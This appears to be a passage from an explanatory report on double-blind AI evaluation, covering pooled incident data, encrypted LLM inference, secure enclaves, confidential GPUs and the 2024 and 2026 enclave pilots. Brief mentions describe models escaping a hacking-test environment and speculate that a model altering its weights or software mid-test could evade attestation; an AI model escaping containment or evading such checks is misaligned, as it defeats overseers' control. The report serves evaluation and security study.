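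Each firm encrypts a spreadsheet on its own machine and sends it to a central server. The server adds up matching cells across the spreadsheets but cannot read them. Every firm must apply its own secret key to open the result. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the team's explanation that nobody can unlock any data without all the keys, and that participants protect themselves by agreeing to unlock only the result. This would give C a veto, but it would also let a developer that had lost interest block the result.

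For the first run, in 2020, large companies entered their defences and their losses over two years. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports 50 incidents across seven companies, though a later paper from the team gives the number of companies as six. The seven averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in revenue. Three kinds of failure had each cost more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised network ports, and managing logs poorly. Every company had said that it blocked unauthorised ports, and without the pooled losses, each might have kept treating that problem as solved.

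The team then used SCRAM to survey 84 municipalities (Weitzner, 2024, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*). It later ran the platform for 25 American firms in one industry, with combined revenue of $23 billion. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports that these firms entered any incidents from January 2021 to June 2023 that cost more than $5,000, and rated themselves on 22 security controls. For each incident, a firm could name up to five controls that had failed, and the software divided the loss equally among them. Three firms reported four incidents, with losses of $580,000 in total. Failure to evaluate employees' skills accounted for $325,000 of that.

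SCRAM can only add, but the team used it to produce distributions by having each firm enter a 1 in the band that applied to it and a 0 in the others. If A, B, C and D did this for "no incidents", "1 to 3" and "more than 3", they would learn that one of them was in the first band, two were in the second and one was in the third. They could also copy the list of failed controls. With a shared list of causes, the four developers whose models got out of Irregular's test environment could each have entered a 1 next to "test machine had internet access" and seen a total of 4.

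The results had limits that would be at least as serious for AI developers. Four incidents are too few to support much of a risk model, and Reynolds and colleagues say their model took some "art mixed with science". The firms reported their own data, and nobody could check individual entries for mistakes. The firms had expected much larger losses, and several suspected that those willing to take part were better defended than the rest. *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, also showed that the platform's totals reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Recruitment was slow too, because many of the companies invited to the first run wanted to see its results before contributing anything.

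Still, competitors have used SCRAM to add up failures they had kept private, and the arithmetic for A, B, C and D would be simpler than what SCRAM has already computed.

### Running a language model on encrypted prompts

The same techniques could in principle allow a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator does not see the weights and the developer does not see the prompts. With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts its prompts, the developer runs its model on them without being able to read them, and only the evaluator can decrypt the answers. With multiparty computation, the two sides hold shares of the weights and prompts and jointly run the model on those shares.

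Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are slow at running transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Transformers contain functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Multiparty computation needs many rounds of messages to compute these functions. Homomorphic encryption has to approximate them with additions and multiplications, and each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers. When the noise gets too large, a slow step called bootstrapping has to reduce it.

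*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security techniques for AI services, this was the first result for a model of that size, and it assumed three semi-honest parties. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects figures for BumbleBee, a two-party protocol, and THOR, which uses homomorphic encryption. The newest measured result is for Themis, a homomorphic system described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026).

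| System | Technique and hardware | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Multiparty computation, three parties | LLaMA-7B | About 300 seconds per token |
| BumbleBee | Multiparty computation, two parties, CPUs | LLaMA-7B | About 480 seconds per token |
| THOR | Homomorphic encryption, one GPU | BERT-base | About 600 seconds for a 128-token input |
| THOR, in the Themis comparison | Homomorphic encryption, one H100 GPU | Llama-3-8B | 1,652 seconds for a 128-token input |
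| Themis (2026) | Homomorphic encryption, one H100 GPU | Llama-3-8B | About 366 seconds for a 128-token input |

The times for the homomorphic systems cover one pass through the whole input, so they are not times per generated token. They also depend heavily on hardware. Llama-3-8B is about seventy times the size of BERT-base, yet THOR took less than three times as long on it, probably in large part because the two measurements used different machines and settings.

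Other recent results have similar caveats. *ENSI* (2025) handled inputs of 2,048 tokens on an A100 GPU and cut bootstrapping to 1% of the running time, from 62.3% in an earlier system. But its model had only 700 million parameters, and its times are averages over a batch of 32 inputs. *Cachemir* (2026) covers text generation with Llama-3-8B on one A100, but its total time is estimated from measurements of separate parts. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran a two-party protocol on two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs but projected the network delays, which are often the bottleneck in multiparty computation. Adding parties slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), even very small networks took under a second with two parties but several seconds with five.

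How practical this is for an evaluator depends heavily on the length of the answers. At Themis's speed, a thousand short multiple-choice questions, each answered with one token, would take a little over four days on one H100. That is slow but possible, and several GPUs could share the work. At PUMA's speed, a single 500-token answer would take about 42 hours, and a thousand would take nearly five years. A hacking exercise like Irregular's, in which a model works through a long series of steps, would take far too long. The leading models are also probably much larger than 8 billion parameters, which would make them slower still.

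In such a test, the evaluator would be testing a slightly altered model, because these systems replace some of the original model's functions with approximations. The accuracy reported for PUMA and ENSI is close to that of the original models on ordinary benchmarks, but an evaluator would want to check separately whether refusals and other safety behaviour are preserved equally well.

Researchers are still finding ways to speed up encrypted inference. *TurboFHE* (2026), for instance, automatically divides the work among several GPUs. But *From Models to Services*, from November 2026, reports delays orders of magnitude longer than those of ordinary inference and notes that most evaluations go no further than models the size of BERT. By comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which running a workload inside a secure enclave added less than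 7% overhead.

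## How does a secure enclave work, and what does it cost to run a large model in one?

An enclave is much faster than encrypted computation because its processor works on unencrypted data. The hardware encrypts data only when it leaves the chip, so participants have to trust the chip and its maker instead of relying on mathematics as they do in multiparty computation.

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the company could cheat such a customer. It could read whatever its machines process, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results.

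### From the chip's keys to the release of data

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them, which it can use to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature using the matching public key, for which the manufacturer publishes a certificate. A valid signature shows that the message came from a genuine chip, provided the secret numbers have not leaked and the manufacturer has kept its own certification keys secure.

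When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key for it and uses that key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software cannot read the key out of the chip, so a technician who removes the memory modules should get only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk.

Encrypted memory doesn't help if the wrong program is running in it, so the enclave also measures its software. At startup, each layer hashes the next layer's files before handing over control, and changing a single character in those files would produce a completely different hash. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the application.

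The chip puts these hashes into an attestation report and signs it. The report contains a random number the participant has just supplied, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one. It also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The participant uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, and can be sure the connection ends inside the enclave it has checked.

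Each participant verifies the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It sends its data only if every check passes. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, no participant has to rely on another participant's checks or on a central checking service.

### Why builds must be reproducible

Suppose the four developers in the invented example want an enclave to add up their incident counts. A starts the enclave, and C receives a correctly signed report containing a hash that begins with 7e41. C then knows that a genuine enclave is running a fixed program, but not whether that program releases only the total or also sends C's count of 5 to A.

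C can read the source code, but the enclave runs machine code compiled from it. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler adds the time or a folder name, and different files have different hashes. A reproducible build gives exactly the same file every time, so C can build the program from the source it has read and compare the hash with the one in the report. If A has added a line that copies the counts, the hashes differ and C withholds its 5. C could also leave this check to someone it trusts. A single honest person can expose the substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

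The same applies to the rest of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the security promise to hold. If the operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the adding program after C had checked it. Someone therefore has to read and rebuild the operating system too, which is not always possible. Google publishes the source code of the system used in a 2026 pilot, but outsiders cannot reproduce its builds because each one takes private signing keys as inputs.

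Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, because the two companies keep their processors' firmware source code secret. Participants already trust these companies for the keys, although researchers have found flaws in both companies' enclaves. The report still identifies the firmware version, so a participant can refuse a chip with an outdated one. Every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use a special version to target one of them.

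### A meeting place for rivals

An enclave can also protect several customers from each other, because anyone who receives the report can check it. To total the developers' counts, the program would accept one from each developer, release the sum (10 in this example), delete everything and shut down. Each developer would check the report before sending its count. A started the enclave and pays for it, but this only lets A switch it off. A has no more access to the contents than the cloud operator has.

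Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break this arrangement. That is true only if neither the hardware nor the software has a flaw that an attacker could exploit alone.

A double-blind evaluation is harder, because the software that runs the model and the code that scores the answers may be as secret as the data, and neither side can safely approve a program it cannot read. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of the listed functions can send data out of the enclave, so hidden code built only from them cannot do so either. Software checks the hidden parts against the list, and the other side reads the rest. The 2026 pilot did not fully achieve this, because the model relied on proprietary functions.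 Both sides also have to consider what hidden code could conceal in the agreed result, which still leaves the enclave.

### Extending the enclave to graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and an enclave that covered only the main processor would be too slow for them. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The H100 cannot form an enclave by itself and has to join a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that participants must then trust an entire operating system. Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, needs only a minimal one, but NVIDIA's design does not work with SGX.

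In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how an H100 joins the virtual machine. The card has its own secret key and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It agrees on temporary keys with the software that controls it, puts a firewall around part of its memory, and signs its own attestation report. Participants check this report together with the main processor's. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that a model's owner can withhold the decryption key until both checks succeed.

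The card is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the main processor has to encrypt each piece of data and place it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The card then collects the data, decrypts it and stores it in its own memory.

The H100 keeps the weights and prompts unencrypted in its memory, protected only by the firewall. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that a card reads the weights every time it runs the model, and that encrypting them would slow down every read too much. An attacker would have to open the chip package to reach this memory physically, and Gu and colleagues say that would probably destroy the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the product is meant to withstand. Hopper's mode for giving eight cards to one virtual machine leaves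 the traffic between the cards unencrypted.

Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, encrypts this traffic for up to eight cards. Sources disagree about whether it also encrypts on-card memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that it does, but they could not test a Blackwell card. *CloakLM* and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) state that the memory is still unencrypted. The later sources are probably right, because NVIDIA's white paper presents encrypted links, but not encrypted memory, as Blackwell's improvement.

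| Where the data are | H100 (Hopper) | B200 and B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between main processor and card | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Memory on the card | Readable, behind a firewall | Readable, behind a firewall |
| Links between cards | Unencrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight cards |

Adding GPUs means participants must also trust NVIDIA. Most of its confidential-computing firmware is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to work out what it does from patents and intercepted messages between components. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that participants using a machine with eight B300s could not use attestation to check the software that manages the switches between the GPUs, or how that software had configured the switches. The switches should, however, see only encrypted traffic.

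### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without confidential mode on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, keeping the disks, models and GPUs the same within each pair of runs. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced the number of tokens a trained model produced per second by about 1 to 3%. With the default configuration, the reduction was 30 to 40%. Training took 10 to 13% longer, except in one run that used a more compact number format, which took 24% longer.

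Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor. They assumed the security worked and measured only the overhead it adds, excluding the time taken by attestation and start-up.

The calculations run at almost full speed. The main slowdown on a single card comes from communicating with the main processor, because each instruction it sends takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation. That added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the instructions as a fixed sequence and starting the whole sequence with one command. In an artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

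Returning each new token from the card also causes a delay. In confidential mode, the scheduling program has to wait for this copy to finish while the card sits idle. This reduced throughput by 34 to 39% on one small model. In a test with another model, moving the copying to a separate part of the program almost eliminated the loss.

When several cards share a model, they must also encrypt the data they send each other, and software cannot remove the resulting slowdown. It occurs mainly while the model reads the prompt, so it matters less when answers are long. For a model with 229 billion parameters and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss of speed was 14% with 256-token answers and 1% with 2,048-token answers. Benchmarks with short answers therefore slow down more, but at a 14% loss, a ten-hour test would still finish in under twelve hours.

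The same model produced 177 tokens per second in confidential mode when answering one request at a time. A 500-token answer would take about three seconds at that speed. The multiparty system PUMA would need about 42 hours for an answer of that length with a much smaller model, though on very different hardware.

NVIDIA disables its GPU profiling tools in confidential mode, because detailed timings could reveal what a card is processing. This makes it harder for engineers to find out why a model runs slowly. Evaluators who want to study a model's internal workings may also face a bigger slowdown. Verma and Drean report that tools for this had to run without recorded instruction sequences, and that running vLLM this way added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

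### How the measurements compare

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich rented one H100 and ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on it. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5%, and the loss shrank with longer inputs or more simultaneous requests. The researchers do not sell confidential computing, although Intel supported their study. Their results support the claim that a single card loses little throughput, but cannot confirm the figures for eight B200s because they tested a small model on one older card.

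| Source | Hardware and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, well-configured inference | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, stock inference software | 30–40% |
| NVIDIA | B300s, inference with NVIDIA's software fixes | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300s, inference with vLLM | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, inference with vLLM | About 30–50% |
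| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s, training | 18–32% |

All the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential hardware or services. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Some of the companies have published figures unfavorable to their own products, and they agree that most of the performance loss in running a model comes from software that engineers can fix. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is close to the best of its own results, which include losses of up to 7.5%. Yin and Wang caution that their main figures come from single runs.

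The training results vary more. Verma and Drean measured losses of 18 to 21% when they trained all of a model's weights, and about 30 to 32% when they trained only a small set of added weights. The second method needs less calculation per step, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. These losses matter to evaluators who want to train a model further to see what it can be made to do.

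### How large a model fits

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per parameter. The weights alone would need 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, and a machine with eight has only 640 GB. Eight B200s, with 183 GB of usable memory each, have about 1.46 TB, which is enough for the weights and leaves about 460 GB for the model's working memory.

The result depends on how precisely the developer stores each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the same model needs 2 TB, which no longer fits on eight B200s but would fit on eight B300s, with about 2.3 TB. At half a byte, it needs 500 GB and would fit on eight H100s. But the evaluator would then be testing a compressed model and would want to know whether the public gets the same version.

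Loading a model can take several minutes, because all the weights have to pass through the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with software they wrote for confidential mode. An evaluator has to load the model only once per session, so even the slower time would hardly matter.

Models that don't fit on one machine pose a bigger problem. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of the largest models to need clusters of confidential machines. Data centres normally let a network card read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processors and bounce buffers of both machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite speeds of 3 GB per second with confidential mode and 40 GB per second without it. They also cite an overhead of up to 90% for encrypting the network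 traffic. Participants would also have to check every machine in the cluster. Asad and Grunseid used only one machine and did not measure the overhead of spreading a model over several.

They expect a newer standard called TDISP to allow direct transfers again, but the system they tested did not yet support it. NVIDIA is also making the protected area larger. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system places 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a single security domain. If it works as described, developers could run much larger models in an enclave without sending data over an ordinary network.

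## What happened when real models and secret benchmarks were put in an enclave?

Two published trials have tested AI models inside enclaves using PySyft, the OpenMined software from the Christchurch Call project. In 2024 the participants rehearsed with a public model and public questions. In 2026 they attempted a double-blind evaluation of a commercial Google model, in which the evaluator would not see the weights and Google would not see the prompts. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that existing methods for testing proprietary models rarely addressed the evaluator's privacy, so hiding the prompts was the more unusual aim.

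### The 2024 rehearsal

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the first trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined ran it with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Nothing in it was secret. The team used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released publicly in 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests. Five questions are too few to measure a model's knowledge of biology, but the team only wanted to see whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together.

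Anthropic and the institute each set up a few servers running a PySyft "Datasite", which stores an organisation's material and controls who may use it. The enclave ran on a separate machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The organisations had to change their firewall rules before the three systems could communicate. OpenMined has since said that academic work on privacy technology mostly overlooks practical problems such as how to avoid opening new holes in firewalls.

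As in the Christchurch Call project, a researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the material, then submitted it with policies on how it could use the real material and who would receive the result. Staff on both sides reviewed the code, and could check the enclave's attestation, before signing their approval. The Datasites sent GPT-2 and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections only after both sides had signed. The code ran, the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

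With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Almost 27 minutes of that went to agreeing on the computation, and the other 1 minute and 11 seconds to moving the material, running the model and returning the result. The time needed to reach agreement should not grow much with the number of questions, because people approve the code rather than each question. In a test that ran for hours, it would be a small part of the total.

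The 28 minutes do not include preparation. The team had planned to measure the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to get internal approvals, but it published no figure. Those approvals would probably take much longer for proprietary weights than for GPT-2.

Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people read the certificates. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which was a more serious problem for developers. That did no harm with GPT-2, but Anthropic would not want to show an outsider the architecture of its own models.

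### Gemini and the reserved prompts

Google DeepMind announced the second trial on 27 August 2026, and the technical report is *Double Blind Evals*. This time both sides had something to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightest in a family Google released in 2025. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

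AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model responds unsafely to hazardous requests. It belongs to MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language. The pilot used prompts selected from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and even the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards generally did not see them.

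The reserve is valuable because an ordinary test through a developer's API reveals the prompts to the developer, so they can't serve as a secret test again. If the enclave works, AVERI could reuse the same prompts on the next Gemini model and on other companies' models while keeping them secret.

Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues describe the AVERI test in some detail but say little else about Singapore's test.

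The AVERI test ran on one virtual machine in Google Cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts the machine's memory and a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of its own memory. Google's model-serving software ran inside the machine and took requests through a local channel, not over a network. Google has not published the model's size, but if all the weights were on the GPU at two bytes per parameter, the model had fewer than 40 billion parameters. Because the test used only one GPU, it avoided the difficulties of spreading a model over several GPUs or machines, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

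| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Prompts | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Reserved AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private set |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Processors | AMD, with an NVIDIA H100 | Intel, with an NVIDIA H100 |
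| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Published measurements | 28 min 3 s in total, 1 min 11 s of it transfer and computation | None |

### The seven steps

*Double Blind Evals* sets out this procedure for a developer and an evaluator:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and the code that scores the answers. They confirm that they want to work together.
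2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs must fit together closely, each uploads a mock model or benchmark that the other can use while writing code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Both upload their real material and code, hiding parts of the code if they need to.
6. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code, together with a confirmation that the hidden parts call only approved functions. It then approves the code or refuses.
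7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

In the 2024 rehearsal, the two sides transferred their material only after approving the code. Here the prompts and weights are already in the enclave when the code review starts, so both sides depend on PySyft to block any unapproved code.

The AVERI test also handled the answers differently from the general design, in which the enclave scores them and the evaluator receives only summary figures. In the test, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff assessed them. OpenMined states that Google DeepMind could not see the answers. Having staff assess the answers was sensible for a first test, because people can notice things that a scoring program would miss. But Google had to let the full answers leave the enclave, and the test did not show that AVERI could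 have scored them inside it with secret code.

The evaluators do not seem to have had deeper access to the model than an API would have given them. In the test that the paper describes, AVERI supplied prompts and read answers. Trask and colleagues note that some high-stakes evaluations need direct access to the weights, for example to read a model's internal activity or to steer it and watch what changes. An enclave could in principle allow such work without giving anyone a copy of the weights, though neither pilot tested this. Many evaluators would probably value that kind of access more than secret prompts.

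### Hiding code behind a list of approved functions

*Double Blind Evals* proposes a way to hide secret code that relies on programs being built from smaller and smaller functions. At a low enough level, functions such as multiplying and adding tables of numbers contain no secrets because every developer uses them, so only the way a developer combines them is worth hiding.

Suppose two lines of a developer's code multiply a prompt's numbers by a table of weights and then add a second table. The developer hides both lines from the evaluator. Inside the enclave, a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the lines call only functions on an agreed list, such as "multiply" and "add" from a public library like PyTorch. The evaluator does not learn what the lines calculate, but does learn that they cannot open a network connection or write the prompts anywhere that would let them leave the enclave,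 because no function on the list can do either.

The evaluator can hide its code in the same way, but the functions on its list must be unable to reveal the developer's secrets, as well as unable to send anything out. The evaluator usually receives the result, so a hidden scoring program could otherwise copy some of the weights into that result without using a network.

This only works if the developer builds its program entirely from functions that the other side can examine, but Gemini's code uses proprietary functions. The team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering for this project, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the approved list could not cover the rest. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The paper does not specify how much code was left unchecked or what that code did.

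Other developers would probably have the same problem, because companies that run models for millions of users have good reason to write their own fast versions of standard functions. They could write a slower version of their code using public functions just for evaluations, but the evaluator would then want evidence that it gives the same answers as the version the public uses. A reviewer trusted by both sides could instead read the proprietary functions under a confidentiality agreement, but the protection would again depend partly on the reviewer keeping a promise.

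### Where the pilot fell short of its design

Trask and colleagues acknowledge two limits besides proprietary code, and both also conflict with their general description of the method. They call for reproducible builds of every layer of software above the processor's firmware, but Google's operating system does not have them. Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. This is useful evidence, but an evaluator still has to trust that the published source produced the system that was running.

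They also write that no participant should have to trust a central verification service. The 2026 pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, which they acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google. The developer and the cloud provider also belonged to Google. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect, because Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services and neither company was being tested.

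The security firm CENSUS provides some outside evidence about the hardware in *challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for ai*, which reports on its examination of the same type of Google machine, with Intel's memory encryption and an H100. CENSUS confirmed that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but it also found security shortcomings that need attention. Because it examined only the platform, its findings can't establish what Google's proprietary code did with AVERI's prompts. The account of the pilot itself comes from the participants, since everyone who wrote the pilot paper works for one of the five organisations involved.

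### What Google announced

In their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the result more strongly than the paper supports. They write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model remain private to their owners, and that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They mention none of the three limits, but they link to the technical report.

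Attestation identifies the software, but AVERI also had to know that this software would not send the prompts anywhere. It could read PySyft, which is open source. For the proprietary functions, it had to rely on Google's description of them and on the surrounding software to stop them from sending the prompts out. Google may well have been unable to see the prompts, and it had little to gain from cheating in a pilot meant to build trust, but attestation alone did not prove that the prompts were hidden from Google. Elsewhere, the paper makes the weaker claim that the method minimises the risk of exposing either side's secrets.

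Isaac and colleagues claim the first double-blind evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class" model. The claim needs those qualifiers, and calling Flash-Lite frontier class is generous. MLCommons has also used the same Google service, through its MedPerf platform, to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models. OpenMined makes the broader claim that one side had to risk its secrets in every earlier AI evaluation. That is wrong for models with public weights, because an evaluator can download the weights and run its secret prompts on its own machines, a case that *Double Blind Evals* calls trivial. Still, the earlier rehearsal had protected nothing that anyone wanted to keep secret, whereas in 2026 Google let an outside organisation run secret prompts on a commercial model under a procedure that both had agreed to. Getting a large company's lawyers and security staff to accept this was probably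 as hard as the engineering.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help with testing very capable models. If a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, they suggest, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This would be useful for hacking tests like Irregular's, but it does not follow from their description of attestation. The hashes record software as it loads, so a model that changed something while running could go unnoticed, unless another program kept measuring the software and could stop the machine. An enclave could more plausibly help before the test begins. If the measured software included the network settings, both sides could check them, and they might have noticed that a supposedly isolated machine could reach the internet.

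### The missing results

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilot's "methodology and findings", but that report describes the set-up and gives no findings about Gemini. Neither the report nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give the number of prompts, the model's scores, the running time or the cost. The version of the benchmark is also unclear, because it appears as AIRR 1.0 in one place in the report and AIRR 1.4 in another.

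The paper claims an overhead of less than 5%, but it takes that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article. The 2024 team also cited a figure of less than 5% without measuring it. That figure is roughly in line with what researchers at ETH Zurich measured on a single H100 with a different model. But nobody has published a measurement of the enclave's overhead in either pilot, even though Google could have run the same model on the same machine with confidential mode switched off and reported the difference.

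Scores would have been even more useful, because they could show whether keeping prompts secret makes a difference. Trask and colleagues cite, as motivation for their work, a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. AILuminate has both public and private prompts, so AVERI could give a model some of each. If the two sets were otherwise equally difficult and the model behaved clearly more safely on the public prompts, that would suggest it had learned the test. Similar scores on both would be reassuring about that model and also suggest that the extra secrecy had made little difference in its case.

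Even with secret prompts, a developer could use an enclave to produce a misleading score if it could order as many tests as it liked and decide which results to release. The paper also cites the finding that one developer tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published only the best one's score. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to receive every result and be free to publish how many versions it had tested.

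*Double Blind Evals* cites the 2024 rehearsal and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing speed. The 28-minute call provides limited support for this. No published record shows how many weeks the agreements took for the 2026 pilot or how many people reviewed the code. Another developer would need those figures to decide whether it could do this for every new model.

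### One developer at a time

Each of these tests involved one developer and one evaluator. An evaluator could compare rival models without combining the companies' material by repeating the seven steps with each company, using the same secret prompts. It would have to review each company's code separately, and one careless setup could expose the prompts that all the later tests rely on.

The four developers in the invented example want a result calculated from the private figures of several rivals, which neither pilot attempted. Their task is easier than AVERI's in one way, because a program that adds 3, 0, 5 and 2 has only a few lines and no trade secrets. All four could read the whole program, which would avoid the problem with Google's proprietary code. The seven steps would need little change beyond requiring four approvals instead of the pilot's two, and C could refuse to approve any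 program that released more than the total. Reaching agreement would be the slow part. Two organisations needed almost 27 minutes to approve a test with five public questions, and four competitors would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

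## How far can an enclave's promise be relied on?

Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes an enclave as separating the roles of running a chip, securing it and controlling the data. This separation is useful only if the people in those roles are independent of each other, and the user still has to trust most of them.

### Everyone an enclave user trusts

Anyone who sends secret prompts or weights to an enclave relies on five parties.

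- The chip makers control the certificates behind every attestation. A dishonest one could vouch for a machine that has no protection, or hide a back door in its firmware. A thief with its certification keys could also vouch for false machines. If the enclave includes a GPU, the user has to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD.
- The machine's operator can switch the enclave off or refuse to run it. An operator that attacks its own hardware may also be able to read what is inside.
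- The attestation service checks the chip's report for participants who do not check it themselves. A dishonest or hacked service could approve an ordinary computer, and the participants would then send their secrets to it.
- The authors of the enclosed software could leave in a bug or a deliberate leak. Attestation would not catch either, because the report would correctly identify the faulty program.
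- Whoever checks the builds tells participants which hash belongs to the source code they have read. A dishonest checker could give them the hash of a different program.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD's design treats the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, as hostile. The design also assumes that whoever houses the server will not physically attack the hardware. In a commercial cloud, one company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the server, so its customers have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware even though the design assumes it might tamper with the software.

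Customers still depend on a cloud company's background checks, access logs and guards to control physical access, even though Asad and colleagues present enclaves as an improvement on this kind of administrative control.

### Does cheating really take two companies?

In some cases, a single company or person can break an enclave's guarantees, although according to the 2026 pilot's paper, a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to do so.

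Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to recover the secret from which each AMD Milan processor derives its signing keys. Milan was the first generation with AMD's current type of enclave. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. A cloud operator has both, so it could carry out the attack alone.

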